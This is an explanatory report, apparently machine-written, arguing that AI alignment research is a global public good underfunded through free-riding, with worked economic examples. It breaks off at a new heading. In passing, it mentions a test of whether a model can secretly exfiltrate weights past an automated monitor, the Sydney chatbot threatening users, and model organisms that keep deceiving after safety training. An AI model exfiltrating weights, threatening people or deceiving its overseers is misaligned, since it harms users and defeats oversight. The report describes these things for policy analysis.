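# Government underfunding of AI alignment research as a global public good

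## The claim that governments underfund alignment research

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people who oversee them. Companies, private donors and governments all fund it, but several researchers think governments spend too little. Their explanation is similar to the one economists give for low spending on a stable climate. When one country pays for research and publishes the results, every other country benefits, so each government has a reason to let others pay.

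### What alignment researchers do

Two projects that won grants from the Alignment Project give an idea of the work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government, launched the fund in 2025. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes both projects.

LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system called Scientist AI. Part of the system tracks where web text comes from and how trustworthy it is, so that the model can separate fact from opinion and is less likely to pick up bad habits from human argument. For reasoning, the system uses one component to propose hypotheses and another to check them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the exchange. LawZero trains the checking component to have as little agency as possible, meaning little tendency to pursue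 goals through its own actions, which should lower the risk of deception or hidden aims.

At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli work on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but researchers find it hard to predict which of many possible solutions a training run will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative, Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The project will test whether trainers can use this predictability to steer a run towards an aligned solution and away from a simpler, misaligned one. It will also test whether a change to the model's architecture speeds up training and improves performance, so a single grant may advance capability as well as alignment.

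Much of the field is at this exploratory stage. The UK AI Security Institute's alignment team thinks no known technical safeguard is reliable beyond artificial general intelligence, the point at which AI matches people across most intellectual work. The team plans to sketch safety cases (structured arguments that a given system is safe), find the gaps in them, and restate those gaps as well-defined problems in established fields such as theoretical computer science.

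Alignment research is part of the wider field of AI safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which AI scientists from several regions drew up, divides that field into development (building trustworthy systems), assessment (evaluating their risks) and control (monitoring systems after release and intervening when necessary). Most alignment research belongs under development.

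Model testing belongs under assessment because testers measure what a system can do, or is inclined to do, without changing it. According to *Our Research Agenda*, the UK AI Security Institute has built more than 80 automated tests of models' skill at cyberattacks. Another of its tests checks whether a model can secretly copy out an AI system's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) while it completes a legitimate task and an automated judge watches.

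Security work deals with human adversaries, such as fraudsters who coax advice out of a chatbot or thieves who steal a model's weights. It would still be needed if every AI system did exactly what its user asked. In one exercise, AISI gave a range of models a large set of criminal requests, including a question about hiding embezzlement from a company's internal controls, and graded how far each model complied.

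These boundaries matter when anyone adds up budgets. The UK AI Security Institute lists alignment as one of seven example research areas, alongside cyber misuse, safeguards, control, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience, so its total budget is a poor measure of what it spends on alignment.

### Public goods and free-riding

A public good is something that many people can use without using it up, and that is impractical to withhold from those who do not pay. Street lighting is the usual example. One person's use of the light leaves no less for others, and a town cannot light a street only for residents who pay their taxes. A global public good has the same two properties across all countries. The eradication of smallpox, for example, protects people in every country equally, including countries that gave nothing to the campaign.

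Free-riding means benefiting from a public good while contributing less than one's own benefit would justify. Suppose several households share a private lane full of potholes. One household would pay $200 for a smooth surface, but it expects the neighbours to repair the lane anyway, so it pays nothing and still drives on the repaired lane. If enough households reason this way, the lane doesn't get repaired, even if none of them bears the others any ill will.

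A government can tax everyone in a country to pay for public goods such as street lamps. Governments have a similar role in alignment research because companies have weak reasons to do enough of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that many of the harms from AI fall on third parties, and that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that exploratory safety research has upfront costs and that much of the knowledge it produces spills over to firms that did not pay for it. It concludes that public grants remain essential. Governments should therefore step in when companies hold back, but there is no equivalent body above governments to step in when they do the same.

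Private donors can also pay for research that companies and governments do not fund. All three sometimes back the same project. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists among its backers British, Canadian and Australian public bodies, companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, and philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences. A government may therefore spend little because it is counting on other governments to pay, or on donors and companies at home.

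Free-riding is also easy to confuse with racing, since either can lead a government to underfund alignment research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes countries that hesitate to adopt safety measures because the measures could slow their own AI development while rivals press ahead. A free-riding government wants the research done but would rather have another country fund it. A treaty that eased competition between rivals would therefore do little about free-riding among allies.

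### Three meanings of "underfunded"

People who call alignment research underfunded may mean that spending is below the global optimum, the level at which one more dollar brings one dollar of benefit summed over all countries. They may instead mean that it is below the national optimum, which counts only the benefit to the country that pays. Or they may mean that it is small compared with capability spending, the money meant to make AI more powerful or more widely used.

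A hypothetical example shows how they differ. Suppose one country is the only funder of alignment research, and each additional $100 million it spends brings less benefit than the last. All figures are in millions of dollars.

| Research money | Benefit at home | Benefit in other countries | Benefit worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 200 | 600 | 800 |
| Second 100 | 120 | 360 | 480 |
| Third 100 | 60 | 180 | 240 |
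| Fourth 100 | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| Fifth 100 | 15 | 45 | 60 |

If the country counts only benefits at home, it should spend $200 million (the national optimum), because the next $100 million would bring its own people only $60 million in benefits. If it counts everyone's benefits, it should spend $400 million (the global optimum).

| Alignment spending | Capability spending | Below the global optimum? | Below the national optimum? | Small beside capability spending? |
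|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $200 million | Yes | Yes | No |
| $300 million | $500 million | Yes | No | No |
| $400 million | $20 billion | No | No | Yes |

At $300 million, the country spends more than its national optimum, but the world would still gain if it spent more. At $400 million, its spending matches the global optimum, even though capability research receives fifty times as much. As long as other countries gain from the research, spending below the national optimum is always below the global optimum too.

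In this example, a government that free-rides and calculates perfectly spends $200 million, its national optimum. If it spends only $100 million, free-riding cannot explain the missing $100 million, because the extra research would have benefited its own citizens by more than it cost. The cause has to be something else, such as domestic politics, ignorance of the benefits, or an expectation that donors at home will pay.

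Comparing alignment spending with capability spending does not prove either kind of shortfall. Data centres and chips cost more than researchers, so a lopsided ratio could be sensible. People cite the ratio partly because they can take it from published budgets, whereas finding either optimum requires an estimate of what the research is worth. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, made a similar comparison when the Alignment Project began. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that he thought alignment progress was too slow relative to the pace of AI development. He may well be right, but a comparison of speeds does not show how much any particular government should pay.

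### The argument in four premises

The claim appears mainly in three works. In 2016 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, described safe superintelligence as a global public good, though it thought some country might well pay for the technical part alone. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) said that AI safety "may be underfunded by default" and proposed a joint international research project. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, March 2025), by researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment and other bodies, gives the fullest account. Its core argument, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats, is that free-riding keeps safety investment below the level best for society. These works rely on economic theory rather than budget data, so they give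 reason to expect a funding gap but don't establish its size.

Applied to alignment research, the argument runs as follows.

1. Published alignment research benefits all countries.
2. Governments weigh mainly the benefits at home.
3. Each government therefore pays less than the global optimum would require of it.
4. No world authority makes up the difference.

If all four hold, total spending on alignment research falls below the global optimum. They don't imply that any country spends less than its own interest would justify, or that the ratio of alignment to capability spending is wrong.

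The claim that published research benefits everyone would be weaker if useful results stayed unpublished, or if only a few countries could use them. There are hints of both. AISI says in its research agenda that its work is too sensitive for it to publish all its methods and objectives, but the agenda covers cyberattacks and criminal misuse as well as alignment, so what it withholds may have little to do with alignment results. Blomquist and colleagues point out that states may keep safety tools to themselves to protect a technological lead. Stronger evidence would be alignment methods that worked well for the developer that funded them but that outsiders could not reproduce. Even a country with no AI developers of its own benefits from alignment research, since its citizens use imported systems and gain when those systems behave as intended.

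The British case is consistent with the argument that governments give foreign benefits less than full weight, but doesn't prove it. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the press release that opened the Alignment Project, gave the protection of citizens as a purpose. Transformer reported that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, spoke of protecting "the British public". In February 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* also linked alignment to productivity, faster medical scans and new jobs around the country. But ministers were addressing voters, and would probably have used much the same words even if they had privately given foreign benefits full weight.

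The grants went to projects in eight countries, which is consistent with the premise because a discovery made abroad protects British users just as well as one made in Britain. Evidence against the premise would be a government raising its budget after learning that other countries stood to gain more, with the gain at home unchanged, or an internal spending appraisal that valued foreign lives almost as highly as domestic ones.

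Even entirely selfish governments would not necessarily underfund alignment research. The argument that they would assumes that a country can buy research in small amounts and stop when more spending would return less to it than it costs. Suppose the research in the example came only as a single $400 million project that was useless unless completed. The benefit at home would be 200 + 120 + 60 + 30, or $410 million, so the country would pay for the whole project out of self-interest. AI Impacts had a similar case in mind when it compared the technical problems of alignment to asteroid defence. The argument would be weaker if there were evidence that alignment depends on one decisive success rather than a steady accumulation of results, and that some country would benefit enough to justify paying the full cost.

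No world authority has the power to tax countries for research, and nobody disputes this. The premise is still vulnerable because other arrangements could fill the gap. Governments can pool money by agreement, donors can contribute, and national law can make companies pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that requiring AI firms to insure themselves through a mutual insurer, which they would own together, would in effect enrol them in a joint venture on safety research. To count against the premise, such arrangements would have to raise total spending to or near the global optimum and keep it there. The Alignment Project shows that governments can pool money, but voluntary programmes are easy to interrupt. In February 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced a second round for that summer. The UK AI Security Institute has since closed applications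 and considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026, although it expects to run other academic grants.

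## Whether alignment research is a public good, and for whom

The argument for a funding gap begins with the claim that published alignment research benefits all countries. Testing that claim means checking whether research results have the two properties of a public good. Goods fall into four types depending on which of these properties they have, and Blomquist and colleagues illustrate the types with international examples.

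| | The owner can keep others out | The owner cannot keep others out |
|---|---|---|
| **Use leaves less for others** | Private good (an oil reserve) | Common good (ocean fish) |
| **Use leaves just as much for others** | Club good (a satellite network) | Public good (a stable climate) |

A club good is one that a group can share while keeping outsiders away from it.

### Five cases

Computing power, money and skilled researchers are scarce, and whoever holds them can refuse to share. The results of research are different, so the table below covers only the results.

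| Research result | Does use deplete it? | Can the holder keep others out? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published interpretability method | No | No | Public good |
| Published training technique that also improves the product | No | No | Public good with a large private return |
| Unpublished method inside a company | No | Yes | Club good with one member, so private in practice |
| Government's confidential test of a model | No | Yes | Club good |
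| Shared safety dataset | Usually not | Depends on the access rules | Public good if open, club good if restricted |

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal numbers to try to work out what it is doing. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) describes a project in which researchers located concepts such as deception and unsafe code inside a language model, and could then change the model's behaviour by turning those concepts up or down. Any laboratory can copy such a method without leaving less of it for others, and once it is published nobody can make it secret again.

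The same is true of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Researchers first developed RLHF as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more helpful, so a company might well pay for it even though it is a public good.

A company may keep a method secret to protect a commercial lead or because it fears that publication would help attackers. Rivals then can't use the method, but everyone who uses the company's products benefits if it works.

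A government's confidential test is similar. The findings may go only to the developer and a few allied agencies, because bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation face limits on what they can publish. If the developer fixes a fault the test found, users in every country benefit, but other developers learn nothing that would help them fix their own models.

The owner of a safety dataset, such as examples of harmful requests or people's ratings of model answers, can let anyone download it or restrict access. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a national trust that would control commercial developers' access to training data, including human feedback, and charge them for it. A dataset of test questions also becomes less useful if developers train their models on it, because a good score then no longer shows that a model behaves well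 elsewhere.

In most of these cases, outsiders can use the result only because someone chose to publish it. A stable climate is different, since no government could reserve it for its own citizens. A government could prevent other countries from free-riding on the alignment research it funds by keeping the results secret. But secrecy would often defeat the purpose of the funding. If the country's citizens use imported AI systems, a new method doesn't help them until the foreign developer has it.

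### The Oxford Martin and Carnegie paper

Blomquist and colleagues distinguish the good from the tools that help supply it. In climate policy, the good is a stable climate, and an emissions treaty is one of the tools. In AI, on one version of their framework, the good is AI systems that are safe and controllable, and the tools include test methods and technical standards. Protecting one country from an uncontrolled system does not reduce another's protection, and the benefit crosses borders because the system's failures would. The tools may be easier to withhold. A company can patent a method, for example, and a country may lack people who know how to apply it.

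The paper treats knowledge as a public good in its own right or as another tool. Knowledge doesn't wear out, and it may become more valuable as more people contribute to it. It is also hard to contain. Intellectual property law can delay an advance's spread, but AI researchers have usually posted their papers and code openly, so advances tend to spread through the field. This is why the paper predicts that companies and countries will free-ride.

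This reasoning holds for published results, but companies can stop publishing theirs. The reasoning also applies better to AI safety as a whole than to alignment research. The paper lists some safety work that researchers can separate from capability work, including tools that detect harmful content, test protocols, incident plans and shutdown mechanisms. It classes technical alignment research as closely tied to capability, along with reliability improvements and methods for supervising advanced systems. In what the paper calls the "safety-capability paradox", some safety measures need advanced capabilities or produce them.

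They also see dangers in the public-good label. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and states that build the most advanced systems may escape blame for neglecting it. Companies may invest less if the world expects them to give their results away. A company could also pass off capability research as safety work, a practice known as safety-washing.

Developing countries have their own reasons for suspicion. They have had little part in building advanced AI, yet common safety rules could slow their access to it. Their similar complaint in climate negotiations led to the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Some critics also argue that the language of public goods limits the state's role to repairing market failures and draws attention away from unequal access.

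Most of these objections concern how governments and companies would use the label "public good", and don't challenge the economic argument. The link between alignment research and AI capability is a more serious objection because it means the research might leave some countries worse off. The paper leaves the matter open, proposing questions for further study and recommending no particular policy.

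### Companies' own reasons to pay

Governments would have little need to fund alignment research if companies paid for it themselves, and companies have good reasons to pay. Microsoft's reputation suffered when its newly launched Bing chatbot threatened users under an alter ego called Sydney. Carmakers and hospitals need systems that keep working in unfamiliar conditions. If safe products sell better, a developer can recover the cost of the research from its customers.

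Delaney and colleagues examined how far these incentives reach. They searched company websites and a preprint server for papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024, and kept the 80 that were relevant to building AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, a wider field than alignment. They sorted these papers by research area. Because a count of papers misses unpublished work, they also judged how much research in each area would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful.

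Work on human feedback accounted for 31 papers, interpretability for 19, robustness to unusual or hostile inputs for 10, and safety evaluations for 9. The other seven areas shared the remaining 11. The study expected companies to keep neglecting three of them:

- Model organisms of misalignment (one paper). Researchers build simple models that deceive or otherwise misbehave, then test whether safety techniques work on them.
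- Multi-agent safety (no papers). This covers the risks that arise when AI systems interact with one another.
- Safety by design (two papers). Researchers look for new ways to build AI that is safe from the start, for example with formal proofs about how it will behave.

The companies had also published nothing on controlling AI systems they don't trust, but Delaney and colleagues left this area off the list, which implies they expected the companies' interest in it to grow.

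Incentives also vary within each area. According to the study, companies would probably prefer feedback methods they can use now over speculative ones such as debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges. The public also can't always rely on the work that companies do fund, because a developer that writes its own safety tests has a reason to make them easy to pass.

Later evidence bears on these forecasts only indirectly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that developers now use AI systems to automate major parts of their own safety and oversight work. That gives them a commercial need for control methods, as the 2024 study implied. The report also describes some safety practices for multi-agent systems as still needing research, which suggests that the gap there has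 not closed. Scientist AI, an attempt at safety by design, fits the forecast as well, since it comes from a non-profit, LawZero, and has a grant from the Alignment Project. However, one project is little evidence of what companies are doing.

Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* offers an economic explanation for this pattern. Economists find that the benefits of intangible assets, such as algorithms, spill over to other firms more often than the benefits of tangible assets do, and most safety research is intangible. The spillovers matter most for exploratory work, which has high upfront costs.

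Suppose a refinement to RLHF costs $10 million and earns $15 million for each of four developers that use it. Any one of them could profitably pay for it, even if the other three copy the result. Now suppose an exploratory project costs $50 million and would earn each of the four $30 million. Together they would gain $70 million after costs, but a developer that paid alone would lose $20 million.

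Trout thinks much exploratory work remains because the relevant fields are young. By his account, serious research on controlling untrusted AI began in 2024, and interpretability took off only around 2020. He works for an AI insurer and recommends compulsory insurance, so he has an interest in finding that the market falls short, although his employer did not fund the paper. His case rests on standard economics, but he infers the shortfall rather than measuring it.

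Reputation may also be a weaker incentive than the Sydney episode suggests, because AI companies partly share a reputation. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 set off a backlash against the whole American nuclear industry. A careless AI developer could likewise do great harm to its competitors while suffering only part of the damage itself. Competition also weakens the incentive to spend on safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites earlier models in which the value of arriving first has this effect.

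Companies therefore pay for a good deal of alignment research, especially the kind that improves their products. The objection is much weaker for exploratory work.

### Whether every country gains

An alignment result can make AI more capable as well as safer. Delaney and colleagues expect better interpretability to speed up the science of deep learning and make useful systems easier to design. For many countries that would be a further benefit. But a government would count publication as a loss if it feared a rival with more capable AI more than the accidents the research would prevent.

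*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* argues that countries can share much of what safety researchers learn with little or no competitive disadvantage, at least outside sensitive intellectual property. This is expert judgement rather than measurement, and the exception could cover much alignment research, since companies have most reason to guard the methods that improve their products. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that countries could share results through trusted intermediaries, or publish the principles and withhold technical details. Either arrangement would protect the funder but make part of the result a club good.

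Even a result that adds nothing to capability could backfire. Drivers with better brakes may drive faster, and states with safer technology may deploy it sooner. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models this effect, known as risk compensation, in a race between two states for a decisive military or political advantage. Each state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of a technology it can build, or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version it understands better. The most powerful version gives a state its best chance of winning but also the highest risk of a disaster that would hurt both states. A state that waits may learn to deploy safely, but its rival may deploy first.

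The model gives victory a value of 0, disaster a value of −1 and defeat a value in between. A lower value for defeat represents greater enmity between the states. In one example, defeat is worth −0.3, which represents fairly low enmity, and one state starts ahead. The final column below shows the overall risk calculated from the example's settings.

| Chance that one use of the most powerful version causes a disaster | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
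|---|---|---|
| 21% | Both wait, and deploy the weaker version if the laggard catches up | About 4% |
| 16% | Both deploy the most powerful version immediately | About 17% |
| 10% | Both deploy the most powerful version immediately | About 11% |

A discovery that cut the risk of each use from 21% to 16% would more than quadruple the chance of disaster, because both states would stop waiting. A further discovery that cut the risk to 10% would lower the chance of disaster, but it would still be higher than at the start.

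This doesn't make alignment research harmful in general. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that risk compensation weakens or reverses the benefit of safety improvements when competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies. Beyond a certain level of safety, further improvements always reduce the danger, and rivals reach that level sooner when enmity is high. The model concerns two states competing for one decisive prize, which is very different from companies selling chatbots. Its numbers are illustrations rather than estimates.

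States might also solve the problem by bargaining. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Some alignment research also makes deployment look more dangerous. If researchers built a model organism that kept deceiving people after safety training, governments would have a reason to wait.

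People may not respond to risk as the model assumes, either. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to a player's position in the race. If position matters more to people than the size of the risk, safer technology would tempt them less than the model implies.

Poorer countries may gain little from alignment research for more practical reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. People who rarely use AI have less to gain from a better-aligned chatbot. Researchers in these countries may also lack the computing power to apply a published method, or access to the model weights that interpretability research requires.

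But a country can still benefit through the imported systems its citizens use. Someone who has never used AI is also safer if the research prevents a disaster that would have crossed borders.

Some researchers outside the leading companies can also use the results directly. Delaney and colleagues note that interpretability research does not need the largest models, and the 2026 Singapore report estimates that models with downloadable weights are only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes sharing computing power and algorithms with countries that lack the means to run these models, with development funds managed through the UN, the World Bank and regional banks.

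A more basic difficulty is that developers can ignore a published method. According to the Singapore report, existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. A result may benefit no country until developers have a reason to adopt it.

### The research that fits the premise best

A funding gap can exist even if countries benefit unequally from alignment research, as long as other countries gain something substantial. In the earlier example, a hypothetical country alone funds the research, and each dollar of benefit at home comes with three dollars abroad. If other countries gained only half as much, the global optimum would fall from $400 million to $300 million while the national optimum stayed at $200 million, so the gap would shrink from $200 million to $100 million.

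The case for government funding is strongest for published exploratory work that no company can soon turn into a better product. Model organisms of misalignment may be the clearest example, since they help other researchers test safety techniques and are less likely to encourage reckless deployment. The case also applies to much of multi-agent safety and safety by design, although a successful new design could advance capabilities. Published interpretability research is just as much a public good, but companies already do a lot of it, so a government grant is more likely to pay for work that would have happened anyway. The case is weakest for refinements to RLHF, which developers need in order to sell their products.

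## How free-riding lowers what each country spends

If alignment research is a public good, free-riding should keep total spending below the global optimum. Economists have a standard way to work out how large the shortfall is and which country pays for the research.

### Samuelson's condition

For N countries, total spending is at the global optimum when:

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here MB is a country's marginal benefit, the extra benefit it gets from one more unit of research, and MC is the marginal cost of that unit. If we measure research in dollars spent, MC is $1.

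The rule is called Samuelson's condition, after the economist Paul Samuelson, who published it in 1954. Samuelson traced the theory to earlier Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers. Bergstrom (2002), in *Allocation and Distribution*, credits Erik Lindahl and Howard Bowen with the same insight before Samuelson.

The rule adds up benefits because every country uses the same research. Two countries can't use the same computer chip at once, so for chips we add up the quantities each country wants to buy. For a published research result, we add up what each country would pay for it.

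To maximize its own net benefit, a country would fund alignment research until its marginal benefit equals the marginal cost (MB = MC). Other countries would still gain from more research at that point, so the sum of all countries' marginal benefits exceeds the marginal cost.

### Who pays when countries don't cooperate

Suppose the world's benefit from alignment research is B × ln X, where X is total spending in billions of dollars, ln is the natural logarithm and B is $100 billion. Each doubling of spending then adds the same benefit, about $69 billion, and the next dollar spent is worth 100/X dollars to the world. B is a round number to keep the arithmetic simple, and the argument doesn't require it to be realistic.

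One country receives 26% of the benefit, another receives 17%, and all the others have smaller shares.

| Total spending | Value of the next dollar to the world | To the country with 26% | To the country with 17% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10.00 | $2.60 | $1.70 |
| $17 billion | $5.88 | $1.53 | $1.00 |
| $26 billion | $3.85 | $1.00 | $0.65 |
| $50 billion | $2.00 | $0.52 | $0.34 |
| $100 billion | $1.00 | $0.26 | $0.17 |

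The global optimum is $100 billion. Without cooperation, the country with 26% pays $26 billion. The country with 17% would pay $17 billion if no other country paid. But once the total has reached $26 billion, its next dollar would bring it only 65 cents in benefits, so it pays nothing, and neither does any smaller country. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no country can do better by changing only its own spending.

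Total spending is therefore $74 billion too low. That money would have produced roughly $135 billion in benefits, so the world is about $61 billion worse off than it could be.

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian found the same all-or-nothing pattern in a model of people who keep a computer system running. When reliability depends on the sum of their efforts, only the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does any work. So if the country with 17% could do the same research for 60 cents on the dollar, its ratio would be 17/0.6, or about 28, and it would replace the country with 26% as the only payer.

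The gap also widens as more people share the benefit. In Varian's model with identical players, adding players raises the best level of effort, but the level they actually supply stays the same.

A country can gain by committing first to spend nothing. If the country with 26% convinced the others that it would never pay, the country with 17% would spend $17 billion. The first country would save $26 billion and lose about $11 billion in benefits, because the total would fall from $26 billion to $17 billion. Convincing the others is difficult because if they also paid nothing, the first country would want to spend after all. Varian concludes that the total is never higher when players move one after another than when they move at the same time.

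In reality, several governments pay at once. British, Canadian and Australian public bodies all back the Alignment Project, and none of the three countries has the world's largest economy. The all-or-nothing result comes partly from assuming quasilinear preferences, which means that the value a government places on more research doesn't depend on how rich the country is. Bergstrom considers this unrealistic because it implies that rich and poor communities would choose the same public goods. If governments buy more research as their countries grow richer, several may pay at the same time. They may also pay for benefits that stay at home, such as trained researchers. Even if several governments pay, total spending should still be too low as long as each ignores the benefits to other countries, because the last dollar spent is then worth more to the world than it costs.

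### How quickly returns diminish

The 26% figure depends on the logarithm. More generally, the value of the next dollar could be proportional to X⁻ⁿ, where a larger n means that returns diminish faster and n = 1 gives the logarithm.

Let f be total spending as a fraction of the global optimum. The next dollar is then worth f⁻ⁿ dollars to the world, and s × f⁻ⁿ dollars to a country whose share of the benefit is s. The country stops when its own benefit falls to one dollar, which gives:

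f = s^(1/n)

The table applies the formula to the country with 26%. The last column shows what would happen if that country and the one with 17% formed a pact to spend as if they were a single country with 43%.

| n | Value of the next dollar after total spending doubles | Spending by the country with 26%, relative to the optimum | Spending by the two-country pact, relative to the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
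| 2 | Falls to a quarter | 51% | 66% |
| 1 | Falls to a half | 26% | 43% |
| 0.5 | Falls to 71% | 7% | 18% |

The country with 26% of the global benefit stops spending when the next dollar would be worth $3.85 to the world, however quickly returns diminish. Free-riding therefore holds its spending to about half the optimum if returns diminish quickly, and to far less if extra money stays useful as spending rises.

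This report started with a hypothetical country that was the only funder of alignment research. It received a quarter of the worldwide benefit and spent half the global optimum, which is what the formula gives for n = 2.

The value of n for alignment research is hard to know. It will be high if few people can do the work, because extra money will soon go on higher salaries and weaker projects, and low if there are many promising problems that nobody has tried. The UK AI Security Institute plans to restate alignment problems in the terms of established fields. If this attracts new researchers, it should lower n but also raise the global optimum, so the gap between that optimum and what countries spend could grow even as the research improved.

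With n = 1, the pact would raise total spending from $26 billion to $43 billion. Its two members would together pay $17 billion more and gain about $22 billion in benefits. Countries outside the pact would gain about $29 billion and pay nothing, so even a pact that is worth joining gives other countries good reasons to stay out.

### Whether benefits follow GDP

The figures of 26% and 17% are roughly the American and Chinese shares of the world economy. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which draws on the October 2026 forecasts of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), puts American output at $32.64 trillion and Chinese output at $21.55 trillion, or about 25.5% and 16.8% of a world total of just over $128 trillion.

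These figures use market exchange rates. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries, China's economy is 11.7 trillion international dollars larger than that of the United States (Statistics Times, 2026) and accounts for about a fifth of world output. On that measure, China would be the sole payer in the example, and total spending would be about $20 billion.

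Using GDP to estimate each country's share of the benefits is an assumption. It makes some sense because a rich country has more to lose in a disaster and can pay more for protection. But if benefits depended on the number of people protected, India and China would have the largest shares. A country with leading AI companies may also gain more than its share of GDP, since alignment research can improve their products. If the American share were 40%, the United States would spend $40 billion in the example instead of $26 billion.

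The largest share matters most. Dividing the remaining 74% among ten countries or a hundred does not change the total, as long as none of them has a share above 26%.

### Why a gift can leave the total unchanged

Suppose the country with 17% gives $10 billion to a common fund for alignment research. If the country with 26% kept spending $26 billion, the total would be $36 billion and its last dollar would bring it only 72 cents of benefit. It therefore cuts its spending to $16 billion and the total returns to $26 billion, so the gift saves the larger country $10 billion and funds no additional research.

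Economists call this crowding out, meaning that one funder pays less because another pays more. The gift's additionality, the share of it that raises total spending, is zero. If the smaller country made a larger gift of $40 billion, total spending would rise by $14 billion, because the larger country couldn't cut its own spending below zero.

The economist Peter Warr showed in 1983 that something similar can happen even when several funders contribute and each would buy more of the good if it were richer. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian extended his result in *On the private provision of public goods* (1986). They found that a small redistribution of wealth among contributors leaves the total unchanged, which is known as the neutrality result, but that a larger one can change the total by changing who contributes.

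Suppose two governments, A and B, each have $90 million to divide between alignment research and other programmes. Each wants its spending on other programmes to equal the two governments' combined spending on alignment.

| | A's budget | B's budget | A's alignment spending | B's alignment spending | Total alignment spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $90m | $90m | $30m | $30m | $60m |
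| After A gives B $20m | $70m | $110m | $10m | $50m | $60m |
| After A gives B $45m | $45m | $135m | $0 | $67.5m | $67.5m |

When A gives B $20 million, A cuts its alignment spending by $20 million and B raises its own by the same amount. Each still spends $60 million on other programmes. When A gives away $45 million, it runs out of alignment spending to cut, and total alignment spending rises.

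A treaty could run into the same problem. If it required A to put $20 million into a joint fund, A could cut its national grants from $30 million to $10 million, and total spending would still be $60 million. If the treaty required $40 million, A would have to spend more than before, but B would cut its spending to $25 million and the total would rise by only $5 million. If an outside donor gave $30 million, each government would cut its spending by $10 million, so total spending would rise by $10 million, a third of the gift.

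Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, review the conditions for full neutrality. The money has to move between funders that already contribute, and none can lose so much that it stops contributing. Funders also have to care only about the total, not about who paid. Someone who enjoys giving for its own sake, which economists call a "warm glow", won't treat another person's gift as a perfect substitute for their own. Governments may have similar motives, such as prestige or influence over which projects get money.

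Crowding out also depends on what the funders know. The economists Barbieri and Malueg found that when funders have private information, crowding out can be less than, equal to, or more than one for one.

A transfer of money between two countries can leave total spending on each public good unchanged, even if the two countries fund different goods. Faias and colleagues describe a case in which countries 1 and 2 fund one good, and countries 2 and 3 fund another. If country 1 gives money to country 3, country 1 cuts its spending on the first good. Country 2 makes up the difference by taking money from the second good, and country 3 replaces that money, so both totals stay the same. A country that funds both alignment and vaccine research could link spending on the two in this way, even if no other country funded both.

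Economists have long doubted that people behave like this. Bernheim (1986) argued that the assumption that givers care only about the total has "untenable implications". *Differentiated Public Goods* (Chung 2024) treats it as an established puzzle that government money does not crowd out private giving dollar for dollar. The neutrality result therefore predicts poorly how much money a gift will displace, and is more useful as a warning that the size of a fund doesn't show how much research it has added.

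Donors can avoid crowding out by making a gift depend on what the recipient spends. In the first example, suppose other countries agreed to pay 74 cents of every dollar that the country with 26% spent on alignment research. Each dollar of research would then cost it only 26 cents, so it would keep spending until the total reached $100 billion. It would still pay $26 billion, and the others would pay $74 billion. Faias and colleagues report a related result from Varian's earlier work that two contributors can both gain by subsidising each other.

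Every country would be better off under this deal than with no cooperation. But the country with 17% would do better still if the others went ahead without it. It would save $17 billion by leaving and lose less than $9 billion in benefits from the fall in total spending to about $60 billion. Matching solves the problem of the main funder, but the countries that pay for the matching can still free-ride on one another.

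### Best-shot and weakest-link goods

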